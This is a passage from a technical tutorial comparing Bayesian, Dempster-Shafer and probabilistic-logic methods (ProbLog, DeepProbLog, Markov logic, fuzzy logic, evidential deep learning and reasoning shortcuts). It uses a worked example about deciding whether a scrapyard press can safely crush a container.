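| Dempster | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Discounting (0.8 reliable), then Dempster | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Yager | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Smets | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.58 |

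Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule give the same result here because "safe or unsafe" is the whole set of possibilities. The plausibility of "safe" is below 0.98 in every row, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision.

It does affect the decision about the object that the scanner called a drum and the camera called a gas cylinder:

| Rule | Drum | Cylinder | Car part | Larger sets | Empty set | Belief that the object is harmless |
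|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discounting (0.8 reliable), then Dempster | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.498 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 | 0.514 |

Only Dempster's rule without discounting would lead the system to crush the object. In Smets's model, the only sign of danger is the mass assigned to the empty set. The plausibility of "cylinder" is zero, so a component that reads just the named labels would miss the danger.

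The alternatives also have drawbacks. Yager's rule, unlike Dempster's, can give different results depending on the order in which reports are combined. Suppose a second gas sensor, independent of the first, also assigns 0.8 to "unsafe". If the yard combines the scanner's report with one gas sensor's and then adds the other's, Yager's rule gives a belief in "unsafe" of 0.67. If it combines the two gas sensors' reports first and then adds the scanner's, the belief is 0.10. For rules of this kind, Dezert and Smarandache propose storing the raw products, including the conflict, and redistributing the conflict only after the last report. With Yager's rule, this gives 0.10 regardless of order, which is odd when two of the three sensors have reported danger.

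Proportional redistribution keeps belief more concentrated, but its result for the drum and the cylinder doesn't show that the sources disagreed. The equal masses of 0.486 look like a well-established even chance. The rule also has two versions for three or more sources. In an example from Blasch and colleagues, one source puts 0.6 on A and two others put 0.3 and 0.1 on B. One version returns a mass of 0.00086 from the resulting conflict to B, and the other returns 0.0072, over eight times as much.

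Dezert, Tchamova and Han, who support proportional redistribution, looked for experimental evidence in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. They designed a circuit in which the currents through three lights stand for the masses the doctors assign to three diagnoses. With both halves of the circuit on, the lights for meningitis and concussion each received about 45 percent of the current and the light for a tumour 10 percent. They conclude that this result conflicts with Dempster's rule, matches simple averaging and roughly matches proportional redistribution. But the circuit adds currents, so it was bound to produce an average, and the result is little evidence of how to weigh two reports on one unknown fact.

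Florea and colleagues note that a general formula by Inagaki covers Dempster's, Yager's, Smets's, and Dubois and Prade's rules, which differ only in the weights they use to distribute the conflict. The mathematics therefore does not determine which rule to use, and someone has to judge whether a sensor failed, the list of labels was incomplete, or the sources observed different objects.

### Converting mass back to probability

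A planner that compares expected losses needs probabilities, so many systems convert the combined masses at the end. The pignistic transform, which Smets named after the Latin for a bet, divides the mass on each set equally among its members:

$$\mathrm{BetP}(x) = \sum_{A \ni x} \frac{m(A)}{|A|\,(1 - m(\emptyset))}.$$

The plausibility transform instead rescales the plausibilities of the single possibilities so that they sum to one. After Dempster's rule combines the reports from the scanner and the gas sensor, the pignistic transform gives "safe" a probability of 0.68, and the plausibility transform gives 0.67.

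The pignistic and plausibility transforms can disagree about which label is most probable. If a scanner assigns a mass of 0.4 to "drum" and 0.6 to "cylinder or car part", the pignistic transform gives drum, cylinder and car part probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so "drum" is the most probable label. The plausibility transform gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, so "drum" is the least probable.

Both transforms erase the distinction between ignorance and known even odds, which motivated the theory. The yard that opened 10,000 containers and the yard that opened none both end up with a 0.5 probability of a battery, so a later component cannot determine from that number that another scan would help the second yard much more. The equal split also depends on how someone lists the possibilities, so this last step reintroduces the arbitrary prior that critics object to in Bayesian methods.

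Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, makes that prior explicit. An opinion about a statement consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which sum to one, together with a base rate $a$. The corresponding probability is

$$P = b + a\,u.$$

The opinion can come from counts. After $r$ cases in which the statement was true and $s$ in which it was false,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

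If the yard has opened eight containers from a supplier and all were safe, $b$ is 0.8 and $u$ is 0.2. With a base rate of 0.7 for safe containers in general, the probability is 0.94. After 98 safe containers, $u$ falls to 0.02 and the probability rises to 0.994.

Other transforms do more harm. Blasch and colleagues prefer one that makes the resulting probabilities as definite as possible by dividing the mass on a set among its members in proportion to the mass each already has individually. If a source puts 0.1 on "safe" and 0.9 on "either", the pignistic transform gives "safe" a probability of 0.55. Their transform, with the small constant they suggest, gives 0.99, so the press would crush a container with almost no evidence about whether it was safe.

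Converting masses to probabilities can also hide the conflict that Smets's model preserves. For the disputed object, the model kept a mass of 0.99 on the empty set. The pignistic formula divides by $1 - m(\emptyset)$, so the remaining 0.01 becomes a probability of 1 that the object is a car part. A system using Smets's model therefore has to check the mass on the empty set before converting.

Some designers skip conversion and treat belief and plausibility as limits on the probability. The press would then crush a container only if belief in "safe" were at least 0.98. This is cautious when the masses come from one well-understood source, but the limits can be wrong after Dempster's rule has removed conflict. *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory* (Brodzik and Enders, 2011) gives an example with objects in a yard. One survey finds that a quarter are drums and the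 rest are cylinders or car parts. Another finds that half are car parts and the rest are drums or cylinders. Together they imply that exactly a quarter are cylinders, but Dempster's rule gives three sevenths. If the first survey leaves a quarter of the objects unidentified, the true share of cylinders is between 0 and 0.25, but belief and plausibility are 0.29 and 0.43, so the true share lies outside the limits.

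Two surveys of one population are not independent evidence about a single fact, so a defender of Dempster's rule could say that it doesn't apply to them. The example still shows that combined belief can't be read as a guaranteed minimum frequency.

### The cost of using sets

A set of $n$ possibilities has $2^n$ subsets, and each of them except the empty set can carry mass:

| Labels | Probabilities to store | Subsets |
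|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of pairs of subsets, so combining two full mass functions on 20 labels takes about a trillion products. Combinations of facts require even more. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, and these have $2^{1024}$ subsets, more than any computer could list.

Using commonalities reduces the computation. The commonality of a set is the total mass on that set and every set that contains it. Before rescaling, Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities set by set, which replaces the trillion products with about a million, plus the work of converting masses to commonalities and back. Designers can also remove impossible combinations. In the Australian report, three allegiances and five platform types make 15 combinations, but only eight occur in its example, which reduces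 the subsets from 32,768 to 256. According to the report, keeping the full list may be wiser, in case later evidence bears on the discarded combinations.

Another option is a simulation that draws at random which witnesses are reliable, discards draws in which reliable witnesses contradict each other, and counts how often the rest imply the conclusion. This avoids listing subsets, but it discards more draws the more the witnesses conflict. It would discard 72 percent of them for the scanner and the gas sensor, and 99 percent for Zadeh's doctors.

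The most common shortcut allows mass only on single labels and on the whole set. This needs $n+1$ numbers, but it cannot assign mass to "cylinder or extinguisher", so it loses much of what distinguishes the theory from ordinary probability.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning takes this shortcut and trains a neural network to output the masses directly. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced a widely used version in 2018, in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, and based it on subjective logic. For each of $K$ labels the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$, which works like a count of past cases. The masses are

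$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k,$$

where $u$ is the mass on the whole set. The probability of each label is $b_k + u/K$, the pignistic transform again.

With three labels, evidence of 12, 0 and 0 gives the top label a mass of 0.8 and a probability of 0.87, with 0.2 of the mass left uncommitted. Evidence of 0, 0 and 0 leaves all the mass uncommitted, while 100, 100 and 100 leaves only 0.01. The probabilities are one third each in the last two cases, so a softmax could not distinguish them. In Sensoy and colleagues' tests, a network trained this way on handwritten digits was much less certain about pictures of letters than an ordinary network was.

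If the uncommitted mass measured lack of knowledge, it would shrink as training data accumulated. The training labels, however, record only which answer was right. Nobody labels how much evidence an image contains, so the loss function has to supply that quantity. A common loss averages the usual classification loss over the distribution that the evidence describes, and adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from zero evidence. If $p_k$ is the true frequency of label $k$ among images that look like the one at hand, this loss is lowest at

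$$e_k = \frac{p_k}{\lambda}.$$

The total evidence is then $1/\lambda$ for every familiar image. With three labels, the best possible network leaves 0.23 of the belief mass uncommitted when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.03 when $\lambda = 0.01$. The network's apparent ignorance about these images therefore depends on the engineer's choice of $\lambda$, regardless of how many images it trained on.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues established this kind of result for a wide class of evidential methods in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They found that the methods can detect unfamiliar inputs well even though they estimate uncertainty poorly, and are better understood as detectors of such inputs. Accounting for uncertainty about the network itself, as an ensemble does, improved the estimates but required more computation. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues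 reached a similar conclusion in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). They compared evidential networks' uncertainty estimates with the spread of predictions from networks trained on freshly drawn data, and the two generally didn't match.

These results matter most when a system combines the masses with Dempster's rule, which gives more weight to the source with less uncommitted mass. Suppose two networks classify a container as safe or unsafe. One, trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, assigns all its evidence to "safe", and the other, trained with $\lambda = 0.1$, assigns all its evidence to "unsafe". The rule gives a belief of 0.89 in "safe". Swapping the two training settings would give 0.89 for "unsafe", even though the data would be the same.

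Low evidence can still be a useful reason to hold a container, as long as the yard tests the evidence score on dangerous objects kept out of training, but high evidence is a weaker reason to crush one. The yard can check the uncommitted mass by training the network on a tenth of the images and again on all of them. If the uncommitted mass on new images stays about the same, it isn't measuring what the network has yet to learn.

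## Applying rules to uncertain facts with probabilistic logic

Probabilistic logic is designed for rules that depend on several uncertain statements. The press rule is one example, because it requires several statements to be true at once and the yard may not be certain of any of them. Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule, by contrast, combine reports about a single question.

### Possible worlds

Suppose a worker has already taken any batteries out of a container. It is then safe to crush if it is empty and depressurised, and it is depressurised if its valve is open or someone has cut it open. ProbLog, a probabilistic extension of the logic programming language Prolog, expresses this as three facts with probabilities and three rules:

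```
0.95::empty.
0.95::valve_open.
0.90::cut_open.
depressurised :- valve_open.
depressurised :- cut_open.
safe :- empty, depressurised.
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and".

A possible world makes every fact either true or false, so three facts give eight worlds. The program treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Nothing is uncertain within a world, and the rules either yield "safe" or they don't. The probability of a conclusion $\varphi$ is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds:

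$$P(\varphi) = \sum_{w \,\models\, \varphi}\ \prod_{i} P(w_i),$$

where $w \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in world $w$, and $w_i$ is the value of fact $i$ in that world.

| Empty | Valve open | Cut open | Probability | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.812 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.090 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.043 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.005 | No |
| No | Either | Either | 0.050 | No |

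The container is safe with probability 0.945. This kind of sum is called weighted model counting, because logicians call a world that satisfies a formula a model of that formula. The idea of building a probabilistic model from fixed rules and independent random choices goes back at least to Laplace in 1814, according to *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. Taisuke Sato later made this idea the basis of a family of programming languages.

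### Why adding proofs goes wrong

A proof is a set of facts that is enough to derive the conclusion, and here there are two. "Empty" and "valve open" are both true with probability 0.9025, and "empty" and "cut open" are both true with probability 0.855. Adding these gives 1.76, which is above 1 and so can't be a probability. The sum double-counts the case where all three facts are true, which has probability 0.812. Subtracting that gives the correct probability, 0.945. With less probable facts, the sum would stay below 1 and the mistake would be harder to notice.

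Treating the proofs as independent is a subtler mistake. It gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.9025)(1 - 0.855) \approx 0.986,$$

which is more than the 0.95 probability that the container is empty, although both proofs require it to be empty. The error also changes the decision, because 0.986 is above the 0.98 that the press needs and 0.945 is below it. As with the two programs that analysed the same image, one piece of support has counted twice.

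### Compiling rules into circuits

Rearranging the press calculation avoids listing every world:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_{\text{empty}}\,\bigl[\,p_{\text{valve}} + (1 - p_{\text{valve}})\,p_{\text{cut}}\,\bigr] = 0.95 \times 0.995 \approx 0.945.$$

The multiplications join parts that share no facts, and the addition joins two cases that exclude each other, an open valve and a closed valve on a container that someone has cut open. A compiler can search for such an arrangement and store it as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. The yard would compile its rule once and then enter new probabilities for each container.

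Some rules have no small circuit. Marra and colleagues point out that circuits can grow exponentially and that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Graphics processors can evaluate a circuit faster, but they don't make it smaller. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress in *DPNL* that a rule that is trivial to check in one possible world can still be hard to sum over all of them. They tested ProbLog on sums of two numbers with uncertain digits, and it ran out of time once the numbers had seven digits or more.

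DPNL computes the probability of a conclusion without building the full set of proofs. It fixes one fact at a time and checks whether the facts fixed so far settle the conclusion, whatever the remaining facts are. If they do, it counts or discards all the worlds that share those fixed facts in one step. An approximate version can stop at any point and return lower and upper bounds on the exact probability.

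For the press, the search could start with "empty". A container that is not empty is unsafe whatever the other facts are, so the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.05, and the upper bound on the probability that it is safe falls to 0.95. That is below the 0.98 threshold, so the yard can hold the container without considering the valve or the cut. The calculation can stop once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold. The bounds cover only errors of arithmetic, since the method takes the network's probabilities as given and assumes that the facts are independent for each input.

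### What approximations discard

A common shortcut keeps only the most probable proofs, which can underestimate a conclusion's probability. This is cautious when the conclusion is "safe". The valve proof alone, for example, gives a probability of 0.9025 instead of 0.945. Underestimating the probability of danger, however, can lead to an unsafe decision. Suppose ten independent faults could make crushing dangerous, each with probability 0.005. A system that keeps three proofs calculates a 0.015 probability of danger, which is below the press's limit of 0.02, so it crushes the container. With all ten proofs, the probability is 0.049, which is above the limit.

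Sampling draws worlds at random and counts how often the conclusion holds. It doesn't favour any particular proof, but its estimates are noisy. If the true risk is 0.02, an estimate from 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.004, so an estimate of 0.015 would not show that the risk was below the limit.

Developers can also train a neural network to imitate the exact calculation, which makes repeated queries fast. Marra and colleagues warn that developers must then check how good the approximation is for their task and kind of inputs. For an irreversible action, bounds are the safest choice because they show how much probability the computation has not yet resolved, and developers can count that amount against acting.

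### DeepProbLog and Scallop

DeepProbLog adds neural networks to ProbLog. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues describe a network that gives a dashcam image a 0.9 probability of showing a red light and a 0.2 probability of showing a pedestrian. If the rule is to stop for either, the program computes a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 that the car must stop.

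The calculation consists of additions and multiplications, so an error in the conclusion can be traced back during training to the network that supplied the facts. Developers can therefore train the network on images marked only "stop" or "go", without labelling any lights or pedestrians.

Scallop, another language of this kind, attaches a tag to each fact and combines the tags as it applies the rules. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, class its semantics as provenance, a record of how a conclusion follows from the facts. The programmer chooses what the tags record, and the choice changes the answer for the press program:

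| What the tags record | Result for "safe" |
|---|---|
| The weakest fact in the strongest proof | 0.95 |
| The sum of the proofs' probabilities, capped at 1 | 1 |
| The most probable proof | 0.903 |
| The two most probable proofs, counted correctly | 0.945 |

A system that used the capped sum for its final decision would close the press, because the sum treats a conclusion drawn from three doubtful facts as certain. The capped sum is quick to compute and may be good enough as a training signal.

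Some systems drop the uncertainty, or even the rules, after training. During training, the semantic loss penalizes combinations of facts that break the rules. After training, the network answers without the rules, so its answers are not guaranteed to obey them. Logic Tensor Networks still apply the rules after training, but only to the most probable combination of facts, according to Marconato and colleagues. Picking that combination first discards the scores, just as thresholding does.

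### Markov logic

ProbLog puts the uncertainty in the facts and keeps the rules strict. Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, instead gives each rule a weight, and a world becomes less probable with every rule it breaks:

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Bigl(\sum_j \omega_j\, n_j(w)\Bigr).$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the weight of rule $j$, $n_j(w)$ is the number of cases in which the rule holds in world $w$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

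Weighted rules make dependence easy to state. Suppose the only rule is that "empty" and "depressurised" have the same truth value, with a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. Each of the two worlds in which they agree is then nine times as probable as each of the two in which they differ. Each statement alone has probability 0.5, but the probability that both are true is 9/20, or 0.45, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

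Weights in Markov logic are harder to interpret than probabilities, because the effect of one weight depends on all the other rules. Computing $Z$ also requires summing over every world. Other rules can outweigh a rule with a finite weight, so a ban on crushing pressurised containers should have an infinite weight, which gives every world that violates the ban a probability of zero.

### Fuzzy truth is not probability

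Fuzzy logic also uses numbers between 0 and 1, but they are degrees of truth rather than probabilities. If a container is seven tenths full, "the container is full" is true to degree 0.7, even when everyone knows exactly how much is inside. A 0.7 probability that the container is full expresses uncertainty about its contents, which someone could resolve by opening the lid.

Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. De Smet and De Raedt consider the rule that happiness requires coffee or a publication. In Łukasiewicz's fuzzy logic, "or" adds the degrees and caps the total at 1, so half a coffee and half a publication satisfy the rule completely. If a designer entered a probability of 0.5 for an open valve and 0.5 for a cut, the same logic would make "depressurised" fully true, although its probability is 0.75 if the two facts are independent.

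With the three press conditions at 0.95 each, the common fuzzy operators for "and" give 0.85 (Łukasiewicz), 0.857 (multiplication) and 0.95 (minimum). The values 0.85 and 0.95 are the lowest and highest probabilities possible under any dependence between the conditions, so a system that uses the minimum operator always assumes the most favourable case.

Fuzzy systems can also give different answers to rules that mean the same thing, a fault that Marconato and colleagues list among their drawbacks. Logic Tensor Networks by default use a logic in which "and" multiplies and "or" computes $x + y - xy$. The press program shows how much this can matter:

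| How the engineer writes the rule | Fuzzy result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Empty and (valve open or cut open) | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| (Empty and valve open) or (empty and cut open) | 0.986 | 0.945 |

The system holds the container under one wording and crushes it under the other because a fuzzy operator receives only two numbers, with no record that both came partly from the same fact. Working from those numbers alone also means that fuzzy systems can be fast, since they never have to sum over combinations of facts. They are a reasonable choice for shaping a network during training or for controlling a matter of degree, such as the speed of a conveyor belt, but a poor way to compute the chance that a container is safe.

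### One lens, three detectors

A weighted model count is only as good as its assumption about dependence. Suppose three detectors view a container through the same lens, which is clean with probability 0.95. Each detector is right with probability 0.99 if the lens is clean and 0.19 if it is dirty. Overall, each is right with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.19 = 0.95.$$

Given the state of the lens, the detectors err independently. The probabilities that all three are right and that all three are wrong are therefore

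$$0.95 \times 0.99^3 + 0.05 \times 0.19^3 \approx 0.922,$$

$$0.95 \times 0.01^3 + 0.05 \times 0.81^3 \approx 0.027.$$

Someone who knew only that each detector is right 95 percent of the time, and assumed independence, would get different numbers:

| Event | Assuming independence | With the shared lens |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.857 | 0.922 |
| At least two right | 0.993 | 0.954 |
| All three wrong | 0.000125 | 0.027 |

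The shared lens can help or hurt, depending on the rule. If the detectors check three different conditions and the press needs all of them, sharing a lens helps because the errors fall on the same few containers. But if all three look for batteries and the press closes only when none of them finds one, sharing a lens removes most of the benefit of having three detectors. Of 10,000 containers with batteries, about 266 would get past all three, instead of one or two. The probability that a majority vote is correct also falls from above 0.98 to well below it.

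A language with independent facts can still describe this dependence. The programmer adds a fact for the clean lens and makes each detector's accuracy depend on it, much like the node for the dirty window in a Bayesian network. Marra and colleagues make the same point about DeepProbLog, whose rules can express dependent statements through shared causes. But someone has to know about the lens, because testing each detector separately would not reveal the dependence. Each detector would be right 95 percent of the time whether or not their errors were linked.

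The same problem can arise when a network infers several facts from one image. If the image determines every fact, a perfect network would give each a probability of 0 or 1, and dependence between the facts would not matter. It does matter when something blocks part of the view, as van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) note in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. The hidden facts may then be correlated, and a separate probability for each fact cannot represent that correlation.

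### Right answers from wrong facts

Training on final answers alone requires fewer labels, but the network can then reach the right answers through the wrong facts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The driving model that represented pedestrians as red lights is one example. Marconato and colleagues give a simple arithmetic example in which a network sees images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 2 and a 3 with the label 5. If it reads these four digits as 3, 6, 4 and 1, both sums are still correct.

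More data can rule out some shortcuts, but not all. The driving rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike in every scene, so a network trained on every possible scene could still confuse the two. Whether a shortcut occurs depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's design.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on real dashcam images. DeepProbLog's F1 score was 72 percent for the permitted driving actions but only 34 percent for the objects that determine them. Its calibration error on the objects was 0.84. On a digit-addition task, the calibration error was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits, so checking the calibration of the sums alone would not have revealed the poor calibration on the digits.

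The same could happen in the yard. Suppose the yard trains a network using only the labels "crush" and "hold", with a rule that holds any container with a battery or a gas cylinder. The network could identify batteries as gas cylinders and vice versa, and still make every decision correctly until the yard added a rule that sends containers with batteries to a worker with a saw. Detectors trained on containers that workers have opened and labelled are much less prone to this error, because their labels specify what each fact means.

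### The dispute over independence

Van Krieken and colleagues studied the smallest task with a shortcut. They trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, labelled only by whether the two differ (the XOR function). A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still answers correctly. In all 20 training runs the network learned to answer correctly, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits and assigned high probability to its wrong readings.

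The data favour neither reading, so a network that reflected this uncertainty would give each a probability of one half. A network that outputs a separate probability for each digit cannot represent this. For two different digits, the readings are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so weighting them equally means giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being a 1. Multiplying these probabilities gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the wrong XOR result gets a total probability of 0.5. Training penalises this error, which pushes the network towards giving one reading all the probability.

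They also prove a general limit on models that treat facts as independent. If we count every combination of facts that fits the training data as well as the true one, including the true one itself, such a model can express every degree of doubt among them only if there is just one, or two that differ in a single fact. Few useful rules meet that condition.

The claim grew out of the traffic-light example in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. If the red and green lamps are on with independent probabilities $p_r$ and $p_g$, the probability that they are not both on is $1 - p_r p_g$. This equals 1 only if $p_r$ or $p_g$ is 0, so to rule out both lamps being on, the network must assign zero probability to one particular lamp being on, even when it has no evidence about which lamp is off.

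Håkan Karlsson Faronius and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires responded in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* with an experiment on that example. They used images of the digits 0 and 1 for lamps that were off and on, and trained a network with independent outputs on pairs labelled only as allowed or forbidden. With both kinds of pair, the network learned to identify the lamps' states almost perfectly. Without the forbidden pairs, whose omission they blame for the earlier result, it reported both lamps as off whatever the images showed. They added that DeepProbLog can express any distribution even though its facts are independent.

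Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the traffic light has no shortcut once forbidden pairs are included. A forbidden pair always shows two lamps that are on, which teaches the network what "on" looks like. No XOR label does this. They agree that the language can express any distribution, but only if the programmer adds further facts, which the programs in common benchmarks don't have.

They also compared several designs on both tasks. A joint model gives one probability to each combination of lamps or digits. A sequential model predicts one lamp or digit, then uses it to predict the next. Some versions were trained only to get the final answer right, while others were trained to spread probability equally over all readings that fit the answer.

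| Model | Training goal | Lamps read correctly | Calibration error on XOR digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Right answer | 99.9% | 0.55 |
| Joint | Right answer | 69% | 0.45 |
| Joint | Equal spread | 76% | 0.07 |
| Sequential | Right answer | 99.9% | 0.55 |
| Sequential | Equal spread | 89% | 0.10 |

All five designs got at least 99.7 percent of the final answers right on both tasks. The table supports part of each side's case. The joint and sequential models were just as overconfident about XOR when trained only for the right answer, so independence does not cause shortcuts. But it does prevent a model from representing its uncertainty, and changing the training goal cannot fix that. No design did best on both tasks, so a developer has to know beforehand whether a task has shortcuts. Marra and colleagues reached a similar position in 2026, arguing that the results apply to systems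 designed to make separate, independent predictions and are not evidence against other systems.

### Making a model doubt its facts

BEARS, a method by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, trains an ensemble of networks one after another. Each network must fit the final answers while predicting different facts from the earlier networks. Their predictions still match when the data determine a fact, but the networks tend to learn different shortcuts when shortcuts are possible, which makes their average prediction uncertain.

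On the digit task, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's calibration error for the digits from 0.69 to 0.37, while an ordinary ensemble lowered it only to 0.64. On the dashcam images, BEARS lowered the error from 0.84 to 0.58. These are large improvements, but the remaining errors are still too high to rely on the probabilities when operating a press. On the digit task, calibration error for the sums also rose slightly, from 0.02 to 0.09. Training time grows with the number of networks, and five to ten were enough in these tests.

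The ensemble's uncertainty is perhaps most useful for deciding what to label. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels where the ensemble was least certain. After 50 requests, the ensemble identified more than 90 percent of the shapes' properties correctly, while plain DeepProbLog and random selection levelled off at about 75 percent.

A system that uses such an ensemble has to apply the rules to each network's facts before averaging. Suppose one network reads two digits as (0, 1) and another reads them as (1, 0). The rule returns "different" for both readings, so the average probability of "different" is 1. If the system averages the facts first, each digit has a 0.5 probability of being 1, and the rule returns 0.5 for "different" even though the digits differ in both readings.

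A single model can also learn the dependence between facts directly. The model in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) starts with every fact hidden and reveals the facts over several steps. It predicts facts independently within each step, but bases each step on the facts already revealed. For XOR, it could choose 0 or 1 for one digit with equal probability and then choose the opposite for the other. The method did well on benchmarks for path planning and rule-based driving, and was well calibrated.

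Equal doubt between readings is a convention, however, because the probabilities depend on how someone lists the readings, as with the equal priors for battery types. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) treats equal doubt as the ideal when the data cannot separate the readings, and *Moose* (2026) aims to extend shortcut awareness to ontologies, formal vocabularies that earlier work on the problem had not covered. A 0.5 that comes from this convention is a good reason to get more labels, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measured frequency in an expected-loss calculation.

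Developers can check for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) counts the ways of assigning meanings to the network's outputs that satisfy all the rules. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight assignments fit. Fixing one of the middle outputs as 1 leaves two, and also fixing the first output leaves only the intended one. The check can be slow for large sets of rules, since the problem is coNP-complete and no known method solves every such problem quickly. It also assumes that the network uses each output consistently, so it cannot detect errors on individual images.

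A few labels for the facts themselves can help more than elaborate training. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) gave a network one labelled image of each digit and otherwise only the sums of pairs of digits. It read 96 percent of digits correctly, compared with 27 percent for a similar method without the labelled images. An older method that also used one labelled image per digit did about as well, so the labels probably account for most of the gain. Handwritten examples of the same digit look much alike, so one image helps a lot. Gas cylinders vary more, so a yard would need labelled examples of every make.

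## Choosing among the three approaches

Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule combine reports about one statement, while probabilistic logic draws conclusions from several statements. A yard with several sensors and a rule with three conditions needs both, so its system can use more than one approach.

### Using the approaches together

The simplest combination uses a posterior from Bayes' rule as the probability of a fact in a logic program. Suppose the yard has good records for its weighing scale and X-ray scanner, and Bayes' rule gives "empty" a probability of 0.995 and "no battery" 0.992. ProbLog can apply the press rule directly to these numbers.

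The program can also use belief functions. Suppose the yard's gas sensor is new, and the engineers treat it as a witness that is reliable with probability 0.90. When it reports "depressurised", belief in that statement is 0.90 and its plausibility is 1. The engineers run the program once with each figure. If the evidence for each fact is independent, the results are

$$0.995 \times 0.992 \times 0.90 \approx 0.888, \qquad 0.995 \times 0.992 \times 1 \approx 0.987.$$

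The press requires 0.98, which lies between them, so knowing more about the gas sensor could change the decision. The yard should hold the container until it knows more.

If the evidence is independent, two runs give the exact belief and plausibility of the conclusion for any rule that doesn't contain "not". If a rule does contain "not", the engineers swap the figures, because belief in "not depressurised" is one minus the plausibility of "depressurised". *Uncertainty in Ontologies* (2011) describes a related Java program for military use that attaches belief functions to an ontology. It is meant for statements such as that a regiment may be at a given position.

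### Two conflicting sensors under Bayes' rule

Dempster's rule combined a scanner's report that a container was safe with a gas sensor's report that it was unsafe. The pignistic transform then gave "safe" a probability of 0.68. Applied to each report separately, the same transform gives 0.95 for the scanner and 0.10 for the gas sensor. With equal priors, Bayes' rule turns these into odds of 19 and 1/9, so

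$$O(\text{safe}) = 19 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{19}{9}, \qquad P(\text{safe}) = \tfrac{19}{28} \approx 0.68.$$

In the Bayesian version of Shafer's witness model, an unreliable source guesses "safe" or "unsafe" at random. The contradiction leaves three cases open: only the scanner is reliable, only the gas sensor is, or neither is. Each case produces this pair of reports with probability one quarter, so Bayes' rule gives the three cases exactly the same relative weights as Dempster's rule does.

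Reports that agree break the match. Suppose two sources each give "safe" a probability of 0.88:

| Method | Probability of "safe" | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, failed sources guess at random | 0.982 | Crushes |
| Dempster's rule, then the pignistic transform | 0.971 | Holds |
| Bayes, failed sources always report "safe" | 0.946 | Holds |

If failed sources give random answers, they often contradict each other, so agreement is evidence that the sources are working. Dempster's rule does not use that evidence. If a failed source is stuck on "safe", agreement is much weaker evidence, and the Bayesian answer drops below Dempster's. (The last row keeps each source's reliability at 0.76, the value that gives 0.88 when failed sources answer at random.) For the press, finding out how the sensors fail is therefore more important than choosing between the two rules.

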